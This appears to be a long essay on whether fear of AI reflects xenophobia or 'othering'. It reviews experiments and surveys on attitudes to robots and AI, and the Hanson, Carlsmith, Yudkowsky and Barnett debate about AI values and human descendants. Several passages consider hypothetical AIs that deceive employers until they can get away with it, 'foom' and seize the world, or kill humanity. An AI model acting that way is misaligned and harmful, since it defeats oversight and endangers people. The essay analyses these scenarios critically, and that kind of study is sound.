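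Pauketat and colleagues also cite an experiment by Stein and others that varied a machine's mind and body independently. People found a complex AI eerie whether or not it had a human-like body, but they found a simple algorithm eerie only when it had one. An unfamiliar appearance can't explain why the complex AI was unsettling without such a body. But people can find an AI eerie without expecting it to harm them. A complex mind may unsettle them because it is powerful, because it is hard to understand, or because the AI seems to be someone rather than something.

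### Favouring humans or disliking AI

Tajfel's participants did not have to dislike the other group to favour their own. A person might likewise prefer humans to AI without feeling hostile towards AI. The difference matters for the othering critique because someone who dislikes AI may be quick to believe the worst about it. Simply favouring humans may lead a person to want humans to remain in charge, but it gives them no reason to predict that AIs will be violent.

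Few experiments can distinguish favouritism from dislike, because most compare only two labels. The German students rated Armin above Arman, but the experiment didn't include a robot without a nationality. The students may have favoured the German robot, disliked the Turkish one, or both. An experiment on AI would also need a neutral comparison, such as a piece of work with no information about who or what made it.

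Research on art has found that people prefer work they believe a human made. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses the judgements of thousands of people who looked at the same 50 pictures, some made by AI. People tended to think that a human had made the pictures they liked best. The pattern held for all 50 pictures and was about as strong for those made by AI as for those made by humans. Whatever people thought of AI, between 33.5% and 40.8% of them chose as their favourite an AI-made picture that they believed a human had made.

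These people liked the pictures, so they weren't recoiling from anything strange in them. They may have credited humans out of loyalty, or they may have believed that AI makes bad art and reasonably concluded that good art was human-made. People with negative opinions of AI chose fewer AI-made favourites, but were more likely to think the ones they chose were human-made. That fits a low opinion of AI, although the AI-made pictures they chose also looked more human-made to everyone else.

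*Beauty Is Human* reports that people's ratings of poems differed by about as much when they guessed whether the author was human or AI as when they were told. Telling readers who wrote a poem doesn't change its words, so the difference when they were told is good evidence that origin affects people's judgements. But judging whether a poem is moving is different from judging whether a machine is dangerous, and a reader can prefer human poetry without fearing AI.

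There are signs of dislike too. Pauketat and colleagues mention the viral use of "clankers" as a slur for robots and AIs. They also cite research in which people were warier of "AI" in general than of automated decisions in a particular field, such as justice or public health. Prejudiced people can similarly distrust a group but get on well with the members they know. But "AI" in general covers every use of the technology, including dangerous ones, so more wariness may be appropriate.

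### Everyday machines and catastrophe

Participants in these experiments reacted to a small humanoid robot, a lifelike android or an office assistant, usually after reading a page or watching a video. Corion's independence did not let it resist people who wanted to stop it. None of the participants had to assess the argument for AI risk concern. Someone may be uneasy about one of these machines without being convinced by predictions of catastrophe, and the reverse is also possible.

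The questionnaires also combine concerns that the debate needs to distinguish. The scale for realistic threat in the 2016 experiment covers both lost jobs and danger to human safety. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of harm do not distinguish realistic from symbolic threats. A participant who scores highly might be worried about unemployment, extinction or the dignity of the human race.

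The participants were mostly members of the public who took part online for a small payment. In the Corion experiments, between 12% and 24% of them worked with AI. Their reactions are useful evidence about public fear, and Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48% of American adults agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The participants' reactions are much weaker evidence about researchers who have spent years on the arguments. The average difference between two groups of participants also cannot show whether the people most afraid of AI are the most hostile to foreigners.

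A more decisive experiment would give people descriptions of equally powerful AI systems and vary the systems' ways of thinking and their goals separately. If an alien way of thinking frightened people even when they accepted that the system's goals were harmless, the critics would have good evidence that strangeness contributes to the fear. If fear depended almost entirely on the goals, the defenders' description of their own concern would fit ordinary people's concern too. Researchers could also run the experiment with AI experts.

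## Are people who are hostile to foreigners also more afraid of AI?

Surveys that measure both attitudes in the same people can show whether those who distrust immigrants are also more afraid of AI. If fear of AI comes from a general dislike of outsiders, it should be stronger among people who are prejudiced against other races, religions or nationalities. It should also divide along party lines wherever views on immigration do.

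Hanson's theory makes a less definite prediction. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* likens favouring humans over AIs to favouring natives over foreigners, but it doesn't claim that the same people do both. Someone who feels strongly that all humans belong together might be unusually kind to foreigners and unusually wary of AI. If people who are more hostile to foreigners tended to be less afraid of AI, that would count against the claim that fear of AI is xenophobia, but Hanson could still be right.

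A positive correlation would also not settle whether fear of AI is a fear of the other. Anxious people may worry about both foreigners and AI, and someone with an insecure job may expect to lose it to either.

### Job loss, dislike and extinction

A translator may expect AI to take her work and still think talk of extinction is absurd. A programmer may enjoy using AI every day and still believe a later version could kill everyone. Only the programmer has AI risk concern, but the translator would score higher on many questionnaires.

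In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) criticise an older measure partly because it combines different fears. Liang and Lee built that measure from four items in the Chapman Survey of American Fears. The items asked how afraid people were of robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing workers, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. Liang and Lee concluded that roughly a quarter of Americans had a heightened fear of robots and AI. Since the score adds fear for jobs to fear of independent machines, it can't show which of the two people had in mind.

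The newer scale has separate questions about AI that recognises patterns, makes predictions, recommends something or takes decisions by itself. Kieslich and colleagues tried it on 891 Germans, who answered questions about AI in lending, hiring and medicine. Respondents saw little threat in a system that identified an illness or recommended a therapy, but were more apprehensive about one that chose the treatment alone. They also saw AI in medicine as less threatening than AI that screened applicants for jobs or loans. Their greater unease about machines that decide for themselves matches the results of the Corion experiments.

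This scale is more precise than the older one, but it covers dangers such as a refused loan or a wrong treatment. It does not measure whether someone expects AI to end the human race.

### Worry about automation and immigration

*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) provides the largest body of evidence that fear of machines and hostility to foreigners go together. It reports twelve studies with 31,581 participants. Seven used existing American and European survey data from 1986 to 2017 and found that people who were more concerned about automation had more negative attitudes to immigrants. In four further studies, concern about automation was associated with support for stricter immigration policies. Perceptions of realistic and symbolic threat both helped explain the link.

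In the last study, participants had to decide whom to lay off. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, they dismissed a larger share of immigrants when the scenario involved automation than when it involved restructuring.

These findings support the xenophobia critique less than they seem to. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz propose that automation makes people feel insecure, which then turns them against immigrants. The critique depends on the opposite order, in which people who already dislike outsiders come to fear machines. The surveys are compatible with either order, but the layoff experiment supports only the one Gamez-Djokic and Waytz propose. Even that effect may depend on the circumstances, since Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang in which learning about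 automation's threat to jobs did not change people's views on immigration.

The studies are also about work. Someone who told an interviewer in 1986 that machines would eliminate jobs was probably thinking of factories, and could have been right about them.

### Robots and human solidarity

In the first study of *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020), 181 people recruited online rated their anxiety about robots, immigrants, and people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation. Those more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about the human groups (r = −0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). They were also less likely to refuse members of these groups as neighbours (r = −0.16) and scored lower on a scale of prejudice against immigrants (r = −0.25). Even the strongest of these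 correlations accounts for only about 6% of the variation between people.

The relationship remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender and conservatism, though for neighbours it narrowly missed statistical significance. However, before running this analysis they subtracted each person's average response from their answers. This common correction for people who give high ratings to everything also tends to produce negative relationships, because anyone who scores above their own average on one question must score below it on others. The result is therefore weak evidence that fear of robots makes people tolerant, and it doesn't support the idea that xenophobes are the ones who fear robots.

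Jackson and colleagues think that robots make the differences between humans look smaller. Christians and Muslims, for example, have different beliefs, but both are made of flesh and blood. To test this idea, they asked 599 people how they would feel about having members of various outgroups as in-laws, bosses, doctors, politicians and military commanders. Participants who also rated a humanoid robot for these roles rated the human outgroups almost 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than other participants did. This may not show much solidarity, since almost any human would seem more acceptable in these roles when compared with a robot.

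Another of their experiments, in which 729 people distributed bonuses in an imaginary community, is harder to explain in this way. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than White workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap shrank to $1.29, too small to distinguish from chance. A later experiment with 583 people found no overall effect on prejudice, but the six studies together showed a small reduction (d = 0.26).

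A critic could also call this othering, arguing that robots have replaced foreigners as the outgroup. That would fit Hanson's account of partiality to humans, but not the claim that fear of AI is left over from hostility to other peoples, because here the human outgroups benefited from the robots' presence.

The two sets of findings may both be right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people who picture robots as a group of beings feel closer to other humans, while people who see automation as an economic change feel that they are competing with other humans for the remaining work. Their data from 37 countries fit the second suggestion. Prejudice had risen more in the countries that had automated fastest, and rising unemployment partly explained why. If they are right, the xenophobia that comes with new machines is directed at other people, and it is worst where people don't think of the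 machines as a group of outsiders.

### Authoritarians and people who favour hierarchy

Psychologists often study prejudice with two measures of a person's general outlook. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for social order, tradition and deference to authority. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to dominate others. People who score highly on it tend to be more racist and more hostile to immigrants. If fear of AI is another prejudice, both measures should predict it.

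Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, gave both measures to 472 adults in Serbia, most of them young women, and asked how far they saw ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. Women who were one standard deviation more authoritarian rated the danger slightly higher, by 0.13 of a standard deviation, with other factors held constant. The figure for men was 0.09, which could easily be chance.

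Social dominance orientation had no significant direct link with seeing ChatGPT as a danger, among either men or women. Women who scored higher on it were more positive about AI in general (0.16), and the figure for men was almost the same (0.17) but just missed significance. People who want some groups to dominate others may like AI because they picture it as a servant, but this is only a guess. Answers to the three questions that measured social dominance were not very consistent with one another, so a real link with fear could have gone undetected.

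Authoritarians don't simply reject AI either. Jovančević and colleagues cite research by Asbrock and others in which more authoritarian people had slightly more favourable attitudes to AI in self-driving vehicles and much more favourable attitudes to AI in surveillance. They seem to have cared about what AI was for and whom it would watch, since people who feared it as an alien presence would hardly want it used for surveillance.

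None of these studies tests the prediction directly, because none measured the same people's views on both foreigners and extinction. The Serbian survey comes closest, but authoritarians are not necessarily hostile to foreigners, and seeing ChatGPT as a danger to humanity is not quite the same as expecting extinction.

There is better evidence on a related question, whether people who favour human hierarchies also deny moral standing to AIs. In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) analysed answers from 283 Americans. They measured "substratism", or prejudice against AIs because they are made of silicon instead of living tissue. Substratism correlated at only 0.16 with social dominance orientation, the preference for such hierarchies. They had expected a stronger correlation because earlier research had found a moderate one between social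 dominance orientation and prejudice against other species.

Pauketat and Anthis then looked at who would exclude AIs from considerations of fairness. Substratism predicted this strongly (standardized coefficient of 0.48), while social dominance orientation had almost no effect (0.02). They suggest that prejudice against machines may be psychologically separate from the wish to dominate other humans. But their participants averaged 2.26 out of 7 on social dominance, so the sample contained few people who strongly favoured hierarchy and wasn't ideal for finding a connection.

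In the same survey, people who saw robots as a realistic threat were not significantly more likely to exclude AIs from fairness, once the analysis controlled for their other attitudes. People who treat a human group as "other" usually both fear its members and deny them fair treatment, but the survey found no clear link between the two in attitudes to AI. Science fiction fans were considerably less likely than others to exclude AIs. This is some evidence against the idea that stories of robot revolts teach people to despise robots, although the fans may have liked robots before they read the stories.

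### Party and age

In the survey that Hanson quoted in 2023, YouGov asked directly about extinction and found no meaningful differences in concern by region, gender or political party. About 69% of respondents supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development.

Republicans and Democrats differ sharply in their attitudes to immigration, so if hostility to immigrants had been a main source of the fear of extinction from AI, Republicans should have been noticeably more afraid. The finding that they were not does not rule out a link among individuals, because Democrats might have feared AI for some other reason, such as distrust of large companies. The finding also describes opinion in 2023, and voters often divide over an issue only after politicians have taken sides on it.

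*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) reports that liberals and moderates were more willing than conservatives to grant rights to AIs and robots. Participants opposed nearly all the rights they were asked about, though not protection from cruel treatment. Those older than 34 were more opposed than younger people.

Pauketat and Anthis found a similar pattern by age. On a seven-point scale of willingness to campaign for AI rights, people aged 18 to 25 averaged 2.96 and people aged 58 to 76 averaged 1.67, though the older group had only 22 people.

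However, the YouGov survey found that younger people seemed more concerned about extinction. The generation most worried about AI killing everyone thus appears to be the most willing to give AIs rights, which is the opposite of what othering would produce. But the surveys had different respondents, so they can't show that the same individuals hold both views.

### Is the worry mainly Western?

If Ali is right, we would expect people in countries where white people were never dominant to worry less about AI. The preprint *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Sweden, the United States, Japan, Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru. Interviews began in 2024 or 2025, depending on the country. One question was whether AI is good or bad for humanity.

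More than one in ten respondents had not heard of AI. Of the 33,803 who answered "good" or "bad", about 57% chose "good". Flanders and Nungsari sorted all the respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position, without using their answers about AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the profiles. Even in the most favourable profile, more than a third of those who gave an opinion thought AI was bad for humanity. Such widespread worry is hard to attribute to one culture or one kind of person.

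The survey also measured openness to human outgroups, with eight questions about immigration and about accepting people of other nationalities, religions, races and languages. Openness helped distinguish AI's supporters from its critics within some profiles. But the strongest predictor overall was whether people thought science and technology make the world better, which was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries. If dislike of outsiders were the main reason for dislike of AI, openness should have been the strongest predictor. However, optimism about technology is almost the same opinion as optimism about AI, which gave it an advantage as a predictor. And "bad for humanity" could mean unemployment or surveillance as easily as extinction.

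Comparisons of national averages are more favourable to Ali's argument. Flanders and Nungsari found the most favourable views of AI in a group of countries with religious and traditional values. Jovančević and colleagues describe a study of people from 48 countries who imagined having an AI as their boss. East Asians were mostly trusting, while Europeans and North Americans were worried or neutral. People from less developed countries had fewer negative attitudes.

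Western countries differ from the others in many ways besides race. People who are used to corrupt human bosses may find an AI boss more appealing, and people in a poor country may hope that new technology will help it catch up. Jovančević and colleagues also mention that Japanese participants in one study were less afraid than Swedish ones of losing their jobs to AI. They suggest that this may be because employers in Japan don't dismiss workers when they introduce the technology, in which case the Swedes' greater fear reflected a greater risk.

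Comparing people of different races within one country would avoid some of these problems. In Pauketat and Anthis's American sample, White participants were not significantly more inclined than others to exclude AIs from fairness. Researchers could test Ali's theory much more directly by asking about extinction instead, and by also asking White respondents whether they felt they were losing status.

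## Why fear AIs more than our own descendants?

Robin Hanson argues that people fear AIs more than their own descendants because they are partial to humans. He says future humans may differ from us as much as AIs will and could also turn on the generations before them, yet hardly anybody wants to hold future humans back. If he is right, danger cannot explain the extra fear of AI. Surveys about foreigners cannot settle his version of the othering charge, because a person can welcome immigrants and still side with humans against machines.

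Joe Carlsmith, replying to Hanson, separates two beliefs behind the greater fear of AIs. One is that AIs are more likely than future humans to kill everyone, overthrow governments or seize property. The other is that AIs are more likely to want things that would leave the future with almost nothing of value. Hanson has to show that both are mistaken before partiality becomes the best explanation of that fear.

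### Wariness of strangers and love of children

Hanson grants in *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* that wariness of what is different often makes sense, because a creature unlike us is harder to predict. Similar creatures also often form what he calls "fertile factions", groups whose members gain an evolutionary advantage by favouring each other. But offspring are a large exception. Children often differ from their parents more than the parents' friends do, and grandchildren differ more still, yet people favour them over almost everyone else.

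Our ancestors seldom had a chance to help descendants beyond their great-grandchildren, and until recently nobody could have descendants without DNA. Hanson reasons that we therefore never evolved to favour such distant or unusual descendants. When people hear that AIs may become very capable and very different, they react as they would to strangers, though he thinks they should react as they would to children. He calls AIs our "mind children" and expects them to inherit humour, love, stories, democracy, markets and law from us.

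A psychologist writing in Quillette in 2017 also blamed an evolved distrust of outsiders for fear of AI, but compared AIs to dogs. Breeders made dogs tamer and in some ways cleverer at the same time. The psychologist expects engineers to do the same with AI, because aggression is a complicated adaptation that does not arise automatically with intelligence. The two comparisons imply different treatment of AIs, since breeders tightly control what dogs are like, and Hanson objects to controlling our mind children that tightly.

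Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, questioned whether AIs would be our descendants. One asked whether super-intelligent llamas would count if people engineered and cared for them. Another imagined animals that adopt infants at random. They would raise many "descendants", but natural selection would not favour the habit, because most of the infants would carry other animals' genes. Hanson could answer that culture has been the main driver of human evolution for at least ten thousand years, so those who inherit our culture are descendants too. People would still have to ask what a particular heir was like before deciding how much to trust it.

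A third reader pointed out that humans also evolved instincts about predators, parasites and hostile tribes. If advanced AIs behave more like hungry predators than like loving great-great-grandchildren, people would be right to treat them as enemies. This reader thought AIs were very unlikely to resemble descendants, but gave no evidence. Even so, there is a gap in Hanson's argument, because wariness of AI is a misfiring instinct only if AIs are no more dangerous than our descendants.

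Carlsmith agrees that people have often mistaken a harmless difference for a dangerous one, but he points out that some differences are dangerous, such as a person's willingness to murder. He also thinks Hanson is wrong to accuse people like Eliezer Yudkowsky of a prejudice against silicon, because they are generally willing to care about the welfare of a sentient machine and don't mind that it runs on silicon.

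### Human values drift too

Hanson's second step is to make future humans look stranger. In another 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he makes three assumptions:

- Humans are very "culturally plastic", meaning that different cultures can give them very different values and habits.
- Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy.
- That pace will become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.

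If change came fifty times faster, twenty years would bring as much of it as a thousand years would at the present pace. People could then share the world with descendants who had very different values and more power. In AI safety terms, those descendants would be "unaligned". Hanson forecasts value drift, a change in people's values that doesn't come from better reasoning.

Hanson compares this with the scenario that most worried his Twitter followers, in which a single AI "fooms", meaning it suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. He finds three main differences between the two. The AI comes from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, a difference he doubts can matter so much. It changes much faster, which he finds implausible. And a lone AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property rights of the people it had overtaken.

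The last difference is a large concession, because people without property rights may not survive. One reader complained that Hanson had not highlighted that everybody dies in the AI scenario. Hanson does not think human descendants are safe either, and in a note added to the post he asked readers how sure they were that fast-changing humans would not kill earlier generations.

The assumption about speed is the hardest to accept. Children take nearly two decades to grow up, and they learn many of their values from adults, so it is difficult to see how ordinary humans could change fifty times faster. Hanson may be thinking partly of emulations, copies of human brains that run on computers. In Quillette he predicted that people would eventually be able to copy them and speed them up, and he regards them as far more human than other AIs. Someone who disagrees would call a world of emulations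 another AI scenario. Carlsmith similarly remarks that "a future without AI" is not a clear-cut category.

Hanson also suspects that much fear of AI is really fear of the future. In his experience, people are cheerful about the distant future until someone describes it in plausible detail. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, and cites the public's rejection of nuclear energy fifty years ago. But one reader replied that he and many of his friends, along with thinkers they follow such as Yudkowsky, welcome new technology in general. A general fear of change would not explain why such people fear AI.

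How far human values can drift depends on how much of them comes from biology. The *Iliad* is more than 2,500 years old, and readers still understand King Priam when he begs Achilles for the body of his son. In the same poem, victorious soldiers keep captured women as slaves as a matter of course. Parental grief seems to have survived the cultural changes that ended widespread acceptance of slavery. Hanson doesn't expect any fixed human core to limit the drift very much.

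Hanson returned to the subject in September 2025, on the day Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the summary he gives in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025), they argue that the process that shapes a mind reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been hard to predict that evolution would produce creatures who like ice cream and artificial sweetener. So, they argue, nobody can know what a trained AI will want once it is powerful, and it could achieve most of the things it might want by killing us.

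Hanson objected that the argument seems to "prove way too much", because selection and training will change human descendants as well. If we divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", the same reasoning implies that they will kill us, even if they are all human.

People had told Hanson that AIs would change faster than humans and that human desires were less pliable. He replied that human culture should also change fast and that it makes us quite pliable. He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares regarded culture as minor compared with DNA, and this is probably where he and they disagree. In a passage he quotes from their book, they predict that AI psychology will be almost entirely unlike anything that humans evolved and then developed through culture. This gives them a reason to exempt our human descendants from their fear, since those descendants will start life with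 human brains. But neither side has shown whether sharing a kind of brain keeps people's values close enough.

### AIs in human jobs

Third, Hanson makes AIs look less strange. In his 2023 Quillette essay, he expects companies to design AIs that think and act roughly like people, because the AIs will do jobs that people do now. He says makers and customers will choose the values that appear in an AI's behaviour. They will also suffer most of the harm when they get those values wrong, so they have good reason to test that behaviour in unusual situations. Hanson admits that an AI might deceive people when it can get away with it, but says human employees might too, which is why employers monitor them.

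Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from what an AI does at work to what it values. A dishonest accountant can keep perfect books for years while he waits for a chance to steal, so his employer will learn little about his values from the books. After Vasco Grilo reposted Hanson's 2025 essay in January 2026, readers disagreed about how much training can reveal. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gave us crude detectors for useful food and ice cream sets them off. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in the same way.

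Even Hanson expects the resemblance to change. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he predicts that AI values will drift along with human values while AIs make up a minority of the economy, and with less human influence once AIs dominate it. By then, people would have to rely on law and trade for their safety.

He defended that reliance in an older post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, which answered the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had argued that humans could not expect to survive in the long run if a powerful AI valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. Hanson said that Chalmers gave no reason to fear robots beyond three familiar reasons for fearing foreigners: our ancestors evolved a fear of strangers, richer people may outbid us for scarce things such as houses with sea views, and foreigners may make war on us or steal from us.

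Hanson thinks differing values matter mainly to the fear of strangers. He considers that fear out of date because trade, contracts, law and treaties now keep the peace between people who have little in common. Shared tastes can even make matters worse by making people compete for the same things, such as houses by the sea. He advised treating robots like "generic foreigners", cautiously but expecting gains from trade. He also wanted humans and AIs to live intermingled under the same institutions, so that alliances would include both.

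Hanson also gives the less reassuring example of horses, most of which could no longer earn their keep once cars replaced them. He expects humans to do better, because they can save money and rely on secure property rights to protect their descendants. Carlsmith's second reply applies here, because Hanson assumes that the law would still restrain AIs after they held most of the hard power, when humans might no longer be able to enforce it.

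Hanson compares that situation to the position of retired people today. Working adults could try to kill them all and take their property, but they don't. He thinks this is mainly because workers fear punishment and disapproval, and because one such revolution would make it easier for somebody else to rob them later. Workers also expect to retire, so laws that protect retired people will eventually protect them. An AI would not expect to become human, but it might expect a newer AI to overtake it, which would give it some reason to uphold a rule against robbing those who have been overtaken.

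His argument works better in a world of many competing AIs, where a robber would have to fear the other AIs, than in one where a single system or a united group has overwhelming power. He expects the first kind of world, and his comparison with retired people depends on that forecast being right.

### Why drift might justify more fear

Carlsmith doubts that the ancient Greeks would be as horrified by modern values as Hanson imagines, at least after thinking them over. But he also considers what would follow if Hanson were right that human values will drift until our descendants create a world with nothing in it that we would find worthwhile. Anyone who cares how the future goes would then have a new reason to worry about future humans, and no less reason to worry about AI. The fact that people have been comfortable leaving the future to their descendants would not be a reason to leave it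 to AIs.

Carlsmith's reply is about the fear that the future will be worthless. Drifting values do not kill anyone by themselves, so the reply gives little further reason to fear that AIs would murder people.

People can take more care over the future without imposing today's opinions on it. Carlsmith would leave room for moral progress that people would endorse on reflection. He also rejects Hanson's talk of brainwashing and lobotomy, using a thought experiment in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Somebody diverts it towards another button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. However, Carlsmith acknowledges that developers do not create an AI's mind from scratch in this way, and that modern training raises a more serious worry about brainwashing.

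### What the ancient Greeks would want

Hanson also appeals to history. We are glad the ancient Greeks did not fill the future with people like themselves, so perhaps we should not try to make our successors like us.

Carlsmith thinks our gladness proves little, because nearly anyone will be glad that they were created rather than someone with different values. If a terrible mistake filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that nobody had interfered.

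He suggests asking whether the Greeks, after careful reflection, would be glad that they had not made us more Greek. Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. If someone could explain to him why slavery is wrong, and he came to agree, then preventing later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. On this view, the Greeks did well not to make us more Greek, because later people worked out something the Greeks would have accepted if they had understood it.

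Hanson cannot easily give this answer, because he thinks reason had only a modest influence on how values changed. On his view, Aristotle might understand our reasons perfectly and still be horrified by our values. If so, the Greeks would have had good reason, by their own standards, to prevent a future like ours, and we would have the same reason to steer our descendants away from values that horrify us. The example supports leaving the future alone only if reasoning improves values over time, which Hanson denies in his theory of drift.

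Hanson could say that no generation should judge the future by its own values alone, but he would then need another standard. He may have one in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, where he compares creating AIs to settling space and expects both to add "admirably" to civilization's total capacity. But people worried about AI want to know what that capacity would be for. A reader of Overcoming Bias asked Hanson whether he thought that no outcome was bad, or only that bad outcomes were extremely unlikely. The second answer would be a forecast that evidence could support or undermine, but to accept the first, people would have to give up caring what the future contains.

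Carlsmith nevertheless thinks Hanson has noticed something important. Even when he assumes that later people's values would be worthless to us, he feels uncomfortable about trying to control them. He believes efforts to align AI should provoke the same discomfort.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith shows how the case for controlling AIs could also apply to people. Yudkowsky argues that value is "fragile", so a powerful agent with almost the right goals could still produce a worthless future. For example, an agent that never got bored might replay one perfect experience forever, and another might put everyone into machines that supply pleasant illusions.

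Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with futures like these. If such differences destroy all value, then to Yudkowsky these friends are no better than an AI that wants paperclips. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would make each person distrust everyone else, and even their own future self, who might have changed slightly after reading a book. Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of othering AIs, but someone who reasoned this way would be othering all other humans too.

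Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with enormous power than an AI that wanted paperclips. But defenders of AI risk concern can't simply say that AIs will have different values, because other people have different values too. They have to explain which differences would be disastrous and why humans are likely to avoid them. If people with fairly different values could all produce good futures, an AI might also produce one without matching our values exactly.

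### Is preferring humans a prejudice?

Some people would want humans to keep control even if AIs were no more dangerous than our grandchildren. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of prejudice for taking this view. Fortune (2023) quotes Musk as saying that Page called him a speciesist for being "pro-human", and that he asked Page, "what team are you on Larry?"

Musk told the story again while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded and later left. He said that OpenAI exists because of that insult (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The story suited his case, since he was accusing the company of betraying its mission to benefit humanity.

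Reports differ on when the quarrel took place. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* follows Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* follows a New York Times report that places it at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015.

The word "speciesism" comes from arguments about animals. *Science and Speciesism* traces it to Richard Ryder in the 1970s and credits the philosopher Peter Singer with popularizing it. Singer used it to mean a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Critics of speciesism believe that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, regardless of species. If an AI can suffer, its suffering would count too under this principle.

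The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) explains and supports his argument. Williams denies that the universe has a point of view. Humans do not matter more to the universe than insects do, but they matter more to us, and our ethics comes from us. Williams asks critics who count only rationality or the capacity to suffer why those qualities matter. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters too, because we also value that. If they are simply better in themselves, he thinks the critics are assuming that the universe has a point of view.

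Williams also distinguishes this preference from racism. Racists who try to justify themselves usually appeal to something besides race, such as a false claim about intelligence, whereas people treat "it's a human being" as a reason that needs no further support.

Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are, and who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed our prejudices, or us. A philosopher who considers only rationality and similar qualities might feel obliged to help them. Williams thinks people could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a human group might defend its culture against a stronger group that wanted to absorb it. He thought the question that would remain is "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post about imaginary alien visitors. Musk asked Page nearly the same question.

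Williams knew that group loyalty often comes with violence and "lies about difference". His comparison with ethnic loyalty therefore helps both Hanson and the people Hanson criticizes. It shows how someone could honourably refuse to let another group replace their own, but it also likens the preference for humans to attachments that have led to othering.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no rationalization. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, not how they must work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it does not answer the moral objection, because a man who turned away a refugee simply because she was not white would be no better than one who cited bogus science.

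Savulescu also argues that people can think suffering is bad without believing in a cosmic order. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, adds that someone can judge from a human point of view that humans are no more important than other creatures. So Williams allows people to prefer humans, but he has not shown that those who refuse to do so are confused.

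AI makes one of Williams's points less secure. He observed that oppressed people come of age when they speak for themselves, which animals will never do. AIs already produce speech, though that does not settle whether anyone is speaking. If an AI asked on its own behalf why being human should count for so much, the answer "because we are human" might satisfy the people who gave it, but it would give the AI no reason to accept counting for less.

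### Barnett's case against special weight for the species

Within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, Matthew Barnett has challenged the idea that the human species deserves special weight. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he argues that future AIs will probably be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If so, he says, treating them very differently from a human adult or child requires a better reason than that they are not human. He finds it hard to be confident that a system as complex as the human brain would lack inner experience.

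Barnett mainly argues against the claim that human extinction would prevent a vast number of worthwhile future lives, so reducing its risk even slightly is worth almost any sacrifice today. An asteroid that ended civilization would prevent those lives, but he says AIs that killed us could still go on to build a valuable civilization of their own.

One reader said that Barnett sometimes seemed to imply that it would be acceptable for AIs to wipe out humanity if they went on to produce more welfare, and compared that view to a Nazi defence of genocide. Barnett replied that extinction would be a "devastating tragedy" for eight billion people and that he did not want an AI to replace him or anyone else. He denies only that human extinction would destroy all the future's potential value.

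Barnett's reply doesn't address the most ordinary reason to fear AI, which is that people don't want to die. They don't need a theory about their species to object to being killed. His argument about the far future also requires the successor civilization to contain something worthwhile, and conscious minds could still spend eternity on something pointless or miserable.

Another reader suggested that even someone who valued AIs and humans equally should want time to study how to make AIs cooperative and peaceful. Barnett answered that governments might use a pause to entrench human dominance, and that a pause would need extensive state control. He also estimated that delaying medical advances by ten years could contribute to about a billion premature deaths. But Barnett has admitted elsewhere that his case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low. So two people who valued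 AIs as he does could still disagree about a pause if they disagreed about the danger.

Someone involved in a survey of effective altruists replied to Barnett with results that bear on Hanson's explanation. Overall, 22.2% of respondents agreed that most of the future's expected value comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings, and about 47% disagreed. Among those who rated AI risk a top priority, however, 36.6% agreed and 29.6% disagreed.

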